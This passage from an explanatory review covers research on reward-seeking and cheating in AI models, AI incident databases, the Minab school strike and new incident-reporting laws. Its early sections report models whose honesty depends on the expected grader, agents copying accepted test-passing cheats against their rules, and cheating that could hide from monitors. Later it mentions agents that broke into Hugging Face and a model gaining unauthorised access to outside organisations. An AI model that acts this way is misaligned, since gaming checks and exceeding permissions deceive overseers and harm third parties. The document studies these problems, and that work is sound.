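| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it expected the grader to reward. When it expected the grader to reward honesty, it broke fewer promises than the early version did, so it wasn't simply more dishonest. This dependence is worrying because an honest answer in a test would be weak evidence of what the model would do when no one was grading. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

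To test whether later versions just absorb the documents better, Højmark and colleagues used neutral questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, and other pairs of authorities, including fictional European Union rules on code. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each of four versions of o3. On average over 14 kinds of test, the gap widened in later versions when the grader was one of the two authorities, and changed little when it wasn't. Better absorption alone should have widened all the gaps. The increase was uneven, though, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests.

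They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tasks. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the training had apparently taught them something broader.

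All the evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run of one company's model, mostly on short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, was the first attempt to repeat the result elsewhere. It applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo may really be different, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result in a new model could mean only that the procedure needs more adjustment. They had to adjust it many times before it worked reliably.

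*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), an Apollo Research paper by Teun van der Weij and others, with colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many tasks, such as working out what the grader wants.

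Training on more kinds of task reduces how often a model can be rewarded for a trick that works on only one kind, but not how often it can be rewarded for working out what the grader wants. Suppose that a training run has 10,000 rewarded attempts. If they are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward up to 1,000 times. If they are spread over 1,000 kinds, the same trick can earn a reward only ten times. Working out what the grader wants works on every kind of task, so it can earn a reward up to 10,000 times in either case.

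*Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough. The boundary between winning and losing is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting chance of reward-seeking requires variety to rise by a roughly constant factor. The model is deliberately simple, and Olmo is a reason to check such predictions against real training runs.

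If the hypothesis is correct, it matters particularly for general AI, because a system that can work in most domains probably needs training in most domains, and reward-seeking should do best under such broad training. The hypothesis also complicates the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong thing, which is to train it on a wider range of examples. Anthropic's success with more varied safety training doesn't contradict the hypothesis, because that training varied the lessons about good behaviour and didn't use an automatic scorer to reward the model for each one.

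### One cheat in a team

Companies increasingly use AI models in teams whose members read and build on each other's work. Vaid studied what happens when one member cheats, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each a single session of a model. A faulty test checked the agents' code. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish, so an honest agent could either fail the test or report it.

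Working alone, agents cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could open a file containing their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in that file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Nearly all of these experiments, including the one that produced the 94% figure, used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Other OpenAI models and two small open ones also cheated more after seeing a cheat, but Claude refused, so the figure doesn't describe AI agents in general.

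A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the 68 agents that worked alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 agents that worked in teams and whose instructions left it out. A list of failures would have included the 34 agents that cheated, but probably not that sentence in the instructions.

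An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Agents may treat "accepted" as permission, or they may cheat because the file gives them a method that passes. The experiments support both explanations, because agents copied accepted cheats more often than rejected ones but still copied many of the rejected ones.

Warnings worked better when they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater in the file led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest teammate reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But when the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

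The results are mixed on whether the cheating habit carries over to new work. Within one conversation, agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, even though the file was empty again, compared with 32% for agents who hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. The habit seems to last about as long as the conversation, unless someone trains later models on the results.

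Vaid's agents also cheated in only one way. Cheating spread from agent to agent in these experiments, whereas Anthropic observed a model move on from cheating to sabotage.

### Chimpanzees and contrived tests

In the 1970s, several teams taught sign language to apes and reported remarkable conversations. Enthusiasm faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim was largely copying his teachers' signs. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compare that episode with research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend. They argue that researchers in both fields relied too much on anecdotes, read human traits into the agents they studied, and lacked a clear theory of what they were looking for.

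The criticism also applies to the lists from 2015 to 2019 and to some newer work. A transcript in which a model writes about fooling its grader is memorable, as signing apes were. Højmark and colleagues include several such transcripts, which they say they picked by hand.

Some of the 2026 research answers the criticism quite well, however. Vaid fixed the predictions and sample sizes before running each experiment and compared agents that differed in one detail. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as a change in a model's behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change, so they don't have to determine its underlying goals. They first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, but had trouble with the model trained to please users.

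One could also answer that an anecdote is sometimes enough. For example, o3's program and its ten answers of "no" settle whether a model can knowingly cheat. Summerfield and colleagues are right that anecdotes are not enough to support larger claims about how often models do this and why.

Even well-controlled tests can be unrealistic. Every one of Vaid's problems was impossible to pass honestly, unlike most real work. Højmark's versions of o3 lacked the safety training that a released model gets. METR admits that its high-stakes research story was probably still obvious as a test, so o3 might have behaved differently if it had believed that real people depended on the result. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would elsewhere, so the error could go either way. Some of the models that Højmark's team examined sided with users because they thought the test rewarded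 it.

METR considered the cheating it had seen "relatively benign (if annoying)", since the models did it openly and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. It was more concerned about attempts to stop the cheating. If a developer penalises every cheat that a monitor catches, the model may learn to cheat only in ways the monitor misses, so a drop in detected cheating could mean that the model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. METR would prefer developers to fix the flaw in the scoring program each time. The same doubt applies to the figures for cheating in newer models, including Claude's zero, though a model that reports the faulty test 84 times out of 84 seems unlikely to be hiding much.

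Outsiders also depend on the companies for much of this evidence. Only OpenAI could supply partly trained versions of o3, and only Anthropic could run its own training tasks. When METR wanted to check whether o3's private reasoning matched its behaviour, OpenAI ran METR's classifier on 2,752 past queries and sent back 25 examples, including the 15 highest-scoring. These were enough to confirm that the classifier worked, but not to estimate how common such reasoning was. Companies may also prefer not to publish embarrassing results, and researchers prefer striking results to dull ones. The Olmo study, which found nothing, appeared as a blog post about a course project.

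## Incident databases and what they took from the lists

Researchers study reward hacking mostly inside AI companies and test environments. For the harm that AI does elsewhere, they and lawmakers now rely largely on growing, publicly searchable incident databases. The best known, the AI Incident Database, began partly with cases that Yampolskiy supplied, but the cases that qualify under its rules are very different from his.

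### From private lists to a shared archive

In the 2021 paper that introduced the database, McGregor argued that companies kept repeating each other's mistakes because the field had no collective memory of its failures. Catherine Olsson, Roman Lutz, Patrick Hall and Charlie Pownall were already collecting cases, some on Google Docs and GitHub. McGregor found such lists hard to use, since an engineer had to page through links to find a relevant case, and each list reflected one person's view.

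McGregor cites both the *Foresight* timeline and Scott and Yampolskiy's classification as examples of researchers learning from case studies, and adds that these researchers had no way to track incidents across a whole population of systems. McGregor also lists Yampolskiy first among the people who submitted incidents. Yampolskiy's incident 1, about YouTube Kids recommending unsuitable videos to children, resembles the timeline's 2015 entry on a filter that let adult content through.

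Yampolskiy's list is one of several that the database grew out of. Olsson, for example, submitted the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, which became incident 3. The Partnership on AI, an organisation funded by technology companies, initially sponsored the project. The Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it, according to the database's *Contact and Follow* page.

### Numbers, reports and rival taxonomies

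McGregor borrowed from aviation and computer security. American air accident investigators keep a searchable archive in which each case has a full report and standard details such as the weather and the phase of flight. Security researchers use a list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which gives every publicly known software flaw a number. It had 141,076 entries when McGregor wrote. Companies can use the numbers to be sure they are discussing the same flaw, and other people can build severity scores and research on the list.

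For the AI Incident Database, McGregor defined an incident as an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused real-world harm. Each incident gets a number, and editors attach every report they can find about it. The Boeing crashes already had 18 reports in the 2021 paper. Collecting several reports is useful because people often disagree about what happened. In the Boeing case, they disagreed about how much to blame the technology.

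Users can search the full text of the reports. McGregor imagines a social network about to launch automatic translation. A search for "translate" returned 40 reports, including some about a man who was arrested because his post saying "good morning" was mistranslated as "attack them".

The database has no official classification. Any organisation can add its own taxonomy if it meets certain standards, and users can filter incidents by whichever one they prefer. This is partly because members of the Partnership on AI often had directly opposed interests and were unlikely to agree on one scheme. Allowing several taxonomies also avoids a weakness of Scott and Yampolskiy's codes, which gave readers only one judgement of who was to blame. But a reader who wants to know why AI systems fail may find a different answer in each taxonomy, or none.

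### What the database kept and what it dropped

Version 2 of the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), dated 1 October 2026, contains the current rules. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The harm need only be alleged because the editors record what sources claim and don't decide every disputed fact.

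Three features of the early lists survive. The database still depends heavily on the press, although the guide now ranks court filings, regulators' notices and other primary documents above journalism. Volunteers still submit cases, as Yampolskiy's Facebook contacts did, but editors check them before adding them. McGregor's paper also ends with George Santayana's line "Those who cannot remember the past are condemned to repeat it," which Yampolskiy and Spellchecker had paraphrased.

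The database mostly doesn't follow the first-occurrence rule. A second crash of the same kind can enter it, whereas Yampolskiy's timeline would have left it out. However, popular products can fail in the same way thousands of times, and no team of editors could write up every case. The editors therefore use the term "variant" for a new event with the same system, a similar cause and a similar harm. They normally group variants under the existing incident, which preserves a trace of the old rule.

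Incident databases now include deliberate misuse. If a criminal clones someone's voice to cheat a relative, the event counts as an incident even though the cloning software worked perfectly. Including such cases makes the databases better records of harm, but it makes their totals less useful as evidence about general AI, because in a successful fraud the software did what the criminal wanted.

Incident databases also leave out the forecast about general AI. The guide normally excludes thought experiments, forecasts and speculative scenarios, so an editor would reject the second half of Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's paper and consider the events in the first half one by one.

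On a fairly generous reading of the guide, seven of the sixteen entries on the 2016 timeline qualify for the database: the false nuclear alarm, the offensive photo labels, the content filter, the reoffending tool, the patrol robot, the fatal car crash and Tay. Seven others harmed nobody or only annoyed people playing a video game. The Flash Crash and the factory robot are doubtful because it isn't clear that AI was involved. Yampolskiy's own rules select failures of intelligence, such as Eurisko's cheating, while the database selects harm. Of the five entries that clearly met his rules, only the reoffending tool also meets the database's.

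Most specification gaming is excluded for the same reason. A simulated boat that circles forever harms nobody, and the guide presumes that errors confined to testing are not incidents. The database still includes the boat race and the *Elite: Dangerous* networking bug, which both seem to have been added when the criteria were looser. One of the reports attached to the bug is Techseen's 2017 list of AI "goof-ups", which also covers Tay and the photo labels, so the database drew on press round-ups, as the timeline had.

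Excluding cases like the boat makes sense in an archive of harm, but those are the cases whose causes researchers understand best. A badly chosen objective now enters the record only when it harms someone outside the laboratory, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By then, outsiders may know much less about the cause than Krcah knew about his toppling poles.

### The other collections in 2026

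Pownall's list grew into the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. Including controversies makes it broader than the AI Incident Database, because people can object to a system that does exactly what its owner intended. Its editors work from public reports and note the technology and the type of problem, such as bias, but they don't systematically record the technical fault. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) argues that the two databases differ so much in structure and detail that their data is hard to combine.

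The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separates harm that has happened from harm that might. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. A serious incident involves death or similarly grave harm, and a disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope.

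Near misses are hazards under the OECD's definitions but incidents in the AI Incident Database. Under the guide, an event is a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a factory robot swings at a worker and a colleague cuts the power, that is a near harm, but if the robot detects the fault and stops itself, it usually isn't.

Language models select and classify the events in the OECD's monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and a small model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger model then labels each remaining event, and each article about it, as an incident or hazard. If the articles' labels differ from the event's, the monitor uses the most common article label. It processes about 1,000 events a day and keeps between ten and thirty. The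 monitor records harms, industries and the people affected, but not technical causes.

On 5 December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a romance scam in Taiwan in which bank staff and police stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to someone who used AI-generated photographs. This near miss is a hazard by the OECD's own definition, but the model classified it as an incident. The hazards listed that day included a warning by Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, that unregulated AI could cause human extinction within years. The monitor thus includes forecasts about general AI when they are reported as news, although the AI Incident Database had dropped such forecasts.

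Three other projects add labels to incidents that the AI Incident Database has already collected.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, has a scheme for classifying AI harm. Its definition has four parts: an AI system, a harm, someone or something that suffers it, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. According to the AI Incident Database, some of its incidents don't meet this stricter definition. The scheme separates tangible harms, such as injury, from intangible ones, such as a violation of rights, but it doesn't cover why the system failed.

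Annotators using the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy record what each system was for, which techniques it used and what went wrong technically. They also mark whether each answer is known or only likely, because news stories rarely include enough engineering detail to settle it. This taxonomy comes closest to what a forecaster would need, since it separates failures by cause and shows which causes are uncertain. But applying it takes expert work, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reported GMF labels for only 188 of more than 750 incidents. CSET's taxonomy covered 214.

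To avoid that bottleneck, MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to assign each incident a risk category, a stage, an intention and a severity score. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test in which two experts and eight models each classified ten incidents. The test measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for close answers and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under EU law.

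After researchers rewrote the instructions for the EU risk levels, the best model agreed with the experts' final answers at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. That was a low standard, because the two experts often disagreed about severity. The researchers also improved the instructions on the same ten incidents they used for the test, and they plan to check the result on new cases. Unlike Scott and Yampolskiy, though, they measured agreement, and the experts' low agreement on severity is a good reason to be careful with any chart of how serious AI incidents have become.

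| Project | Who decides | Sources | Technical causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Human editors | Public documents and news, often from volunteers | Only through added taxonomies |
| AIAAIC | Human editors | Public reports | Type of problem, not the fault |
| OECD monitor | Language models | News articles | No |
| CSET harm taxonomy | Human annotators | The AI Incident Database | No |
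| GMF taxonomy | Human annotators | The AI Incident Database | Yes, as known or likely |
| MIT tracker | A language model | The AI Incident Database | Broad categories only |

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead. It identified them by name, and 123 were children aged 13 or younger, according to an Associated Press article that Airwars quotes. The United States had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guard base, but as of June it hadn't officially admitted harming civilians.

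American forces were using Maven, a Palantir system that analyses battlefield data and suggests targets, and which reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. Nobody outside the military knows what part it played in this strike. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that US officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Former military officials told the news site Semafor that "Humans — not AI — are to blame," Military Times reports, and pointed to stale data that people had compiled and fed to Maven. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

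Under Yampolskiy's rules, whether the case counts as an AI failure depends on whether the system failed at its intended task. Maven's intelligence may not have failed if it correctly processed a list that still showed a school as a military building, but it failed badly if its designers meant it to notice that the building had become a school.

Editors of the AI Incident Database instead consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. That is hard to answer here, because the school was reportedly on an American target list and commanders might have struck it anyway. The editors included the case as *Incident 1492* but hedged its title, calling the system "purportedly AI-enabled" and saying it was "reportedly implicated". One of the two attached articles is from the Guardian, which said in its headline that AI got the blame and that the truth is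 "far more worrying".

The OECD's definition is easier to satisfy because it includes harm that an AI system leads to indirectly. If Maven sped up the decision, the strike is an incident, and the deaths make it a serious one. CSET's test requires a direct link between the harm and the AI's behaviour, so a careful annotator would probably wait for the military's findings. An annotator using GMF could record bad input data as a likely cause and leave the known cause blank.

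Automatic labelling handled the case less well. The machine-assigned MIT labels on incident 1492 give AI as the main cause and "lack of capability or robustness" as the type of risk. Neither label fits the former officials' account, and the taxonomy's category for human-computer interaction would suit over-reliance better. The classifier runs on Claude, according to the database's own description in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, so a version of Claude probably chose the cause for an incident in which Claude is one of the implicated systems.

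The OECD's monitor has at least three entries on the strike:

- OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), from 13 March, is labelled an incident. The stated reason is that AI sped up and informed the decisions, although people made the final ones.
- OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), from 18 March, is labelled a hazard. Its summary gives a death toll of 165 to 180, and the explanation below says that "no direct harm or incident has occurred".
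- OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), from 14 April, is labelled an incident again.

The monitor's methodology explains most of this. It stops adding articles to an event after four days, so later coverage is likely to become a new entry. Only one of the six articles under the second entry describes the targeting error, and the model labelled it an incident. The others are mainly about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and its safety policies. The model labelled three of them "hazard", which was enough for that label to win the vote.

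The strike therefore counts once in one database and three times in another, and none of these records shows what the AI did. If the former officials are right, Minab shows that rapid targeting can turn an old data error into a massacre, because people have less time to check each target. This is a serious danger from AI, but it differs from the one Yampolskiy and Spellchecker had in mind, because the machine wasn't pursuing a goal of its own and people could have stopped it.

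### From press reports to legal duties

Editors who work from public reports can't learn much more about a cause than journalists can. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a Carnegie Mellon University slide deck for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, suggests a compulsory federal repository of first-hand reports that officials could investigate, and an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and the drug industry have long had incident reporting, but that AI did not yet have anything comparable on a wide scale.

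Lawmakers have begun to fill the gap, starting with the companies that build the most capable models.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
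| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

California's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

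- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
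- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

In California, losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if someone is hurt. Deception can count before anyone is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it. That exception is sensible, because without it developers would have to report every successful experiment on scheming to the state's emergency office. New York modelled the final version of its act largely on California's, so its rules are probably similar.

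Whether California's rules cover the attack on Hugging Face depends on their wording. Nobody died, so the clause on loss of control wouldn't apply. The clause on deception might apply if the agents hid their activity from OpenAI, but lawyers could dispute whether the test was designed to provoke such behaviour. The deadline also runs from the day a developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI didn't know about the breach for a week.

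The EU's definition of a serious incident resembles the OECD's. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A model's escape isn't a serious incident under that definition if it causes none of these harms. But under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. The code's other deadlines run from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for most kinds of serious harm short of death.

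In the first test of these rules, the AI Office demanded information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and from Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026, relaying Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the office was still assessing their replies in early December and that formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

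Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases at all. One likely difficulty is that the Act mainly governs AI that companies put on the European market, and OpenAI was still testing its agents. The OECD's definition avoids this problem because it includes harm from developing a system as well as using it.

The new laws would probably not have produced a report on Minab. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, and California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. To learn about an event like that, the public will still depend on journalists, groups such as Airwars and whatever the Pentagon decides to release.

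Even where the laws apply, the reports may not reach the databases. California keeps individual incident reports out of its public records, partly to protect trade secrets and security, and will publish only an anonymised summary each year from 2027. State officials may therefore soon have details of an incident, such as exactly why a model deceived its developer, while the editors of the AI Incident Database still rely on press coverage.

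## What incident counts say about larger accidents

The public databases are the main evidence for how the number of AI accidents has changed, even though they rely on patchy press coverage. In 2016, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker predicted that failures would become more frequent and more severe as AI became more capable, and there are now ten years of records to compare with that prediction.

### Ten years of totals

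The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field. The yearly count had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's automated monitor has recorded many more, peaking at 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

The totals for past years keep growing as older incidents are added. In September 2026 the newest entry in the AI Incident Database was number 1,697. That month's additions included a 2022 case in which a Kansas police lieutenant used licence-plate cameras to watch his estranged wife, and a 2024 knife attack in Zürich that the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT.

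Reported incidents have become more frequent, as predicted. The totals don't show whether the prediction about severity was also right, because each event counts once, however bad it was. For example, there is one entry for a police officer in California who used licence-plate cameras to follow a woman he was seeing (entry 1,697) and one for the missile strike on the school in Minab.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, says the worst incidents are getting worse. Its examples are a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 and lawsuits over deaths in 2025. This may be right, but the worst case in a growing collection tends to get worse even if the typical incident is no more dangerous. Suppose one incident in 1,000 kills somebody. A year with 100 incidents then has about a 10% chance of including a death, and a year with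 1,000 has about a 63% chance.

### From a total to a rate

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Suppose one user in ten million suffers reportable harm each year. There would be 10 incidents a year with the earlier number of users and 120 with the later one, a twelvefold increase with no change in the risk to each user.

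The first user count covers ChatGPT and the second covers all of OpenAI's users, so ChatGPT itself may have grown by less than twelvefold. However, user counts don't capture changes in how each person uses AI. Someone who asked for a recipe in 2023 may now leave an agent working overnight with access to their email, which creates more opportunities for harm.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate harm from use by estimating how often people in the United States turned to chatbots for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them.

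| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |

The estimates suggest that each chatbot conversation became safer for people in distress, but the total harm grew because use grew faster than safety improved. Someone who looked only at the database would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous to these people.

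The estimates are rough. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and published test results for several of its models. Mengesha and colleagues applied these figures to every company's chatbots, though other companies' chatbots may behave differently from OpenAI's. They put the probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell at only 59%, and the probability that both rose at 10%. In the remaining cases, the trend was too weak to classify.

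Trout and colleagues attempted a similar calculation for general-purpose AI as a whole. Their incident index combines database entries, lawsuits, and companies' figures for banned accounts and harmful content. Their use index combines users, messages, computing and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index grew almost fourfold and the use index about nineteenfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

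The direction of that result is more believable than its size. It rests on three yearly figures, and the index is hard to interpret because it mixes lawsuits with banned accounts. The lead author also works for a company that insures AI. When the team compared OpenAI's content moderation with OpenAI's message numbers, moderation actions grew 5.1-fold in a year and messages grew 5.8-fold, so moderation actions per message fell by only about 12%.

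### How reporting changes the count

Before an accident enters a database, someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI had a part in it, record it and tell others. The report then has to reach the database, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Mengesha and colleagues describe these six steps as a funnel. If half the cases get through each step, the database includes 1.6% of them. If the share at each step rises to 60%, it includes 4.7%, so the count roughly triples even if the number of accidents stays the same.

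Press attention can help more accidents get through several of these steps at once, since a public that has read about AI accidents recognises them more quickly. But Trout and colleagues suspect that journalists increasingly ignore AI failures as they become routine, and that this effect is larger. If so, the totals understate the growth in accidents. A bias that stayed the same from year to year would barely distort the trend, but nobody knows whether this one has.

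Self-driving cars allow a direct check on incident counts, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly figures had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. Allowing for late press reports raised the correlation to 0.20. The database had no self-driving incidents in more than half of the months, although California recorded collisions every month.

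This comparison is a little unfair to the database, which was never meant to include every minor collision. But it shows that many collisions can happen in a month when the press reports few. Abraham and colleagues also divided the number of incidents by the miles the cars had driven. The raw count was flat and the rate per mile fell, though the fall was small enough to be due to chance.

Duplicates distort the automated collections most. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for chatbots and self-harm, they found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

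The human-edited database has fewer duplicates but depends on a small number of people. Mengesha and colleagues counted 123 named contributors, who had sent in about five-sixths of its submissions. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that the number of articles attached to an incident often reflects how much work one prolific contributor put in. One such contributor described looking for more articles until the articles added nothing new or time ran out.

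Incident databases capture some harms and companies more readily than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) makes a similar point about 1,331 incidents involving children. A child's injury can make the news the day it happens, but gradual emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a reportable event.

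### Heinrich's triangle

Even a perfect count of small accidents would help forecast a catastrophe only if small accidents and catastrophes were connected. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers insurance company, proposed a connection in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that out of 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety managers later drew these proportions as a triangle with the harmless accidents at the base. Many concluded that a company could prevent deaths by reducing accidents of every kind.

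Heinrich's ratio of 300 harmless incidents to one major accident came from industrial workplaces, and he counted an injury as "major" if someone had reported it to an insurer or a compensation board. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, most of which had caused no known harm in the real world. At 300 to 1, 30,000 harmless incidents would imply 100 major accidents, but Heinrich's definition of "major" would include a broken wrist.

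There is some evidence that less serious incidents are related to more serious ones. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that those with a higher number of less serious injuries were also more likely to have a death. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf (2004) found that near misses and injuries on British railways had largely the same causes.

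Other evidence goes against Heinrich's ratio. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant who reviewed Heinrich's work, could not find the original records, so nobody can check it. Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen (1998) found that deaths in the Finnish construction industry tended to be more common when non-fatal accidents were less common. Under-reporting of small accidents may explain part of that result, but the result doesn't fit a fixed ratio.

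The ratio of accidents to deaths also depends on the hazard. Suppose a company has 1,000 slips a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone, and ten contacts with high-voltage cables, each with a 1 in 10 chance. It should expect about one death a year, almost always from electricity. Halving the number of slips would cut its accidents by almost half but its expected deaths by only about 0.5%.

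### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit. The liquid spilled out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180.

Managers had taken the refinery's low rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was safe. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2007 that the rate had misled them. It mostly reflected everyday hazards such as falls, which have little to do with whether a tower will overflow.

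In the decade before the explosion, flammable vapour had escaped from the same kind of stack at the refinery at least eight times without causing a disaster, and BP had not fixed the problem. Counting these releases would have been a far more useful warning than counting falls, because the explosion came from a larger release of the same kind.

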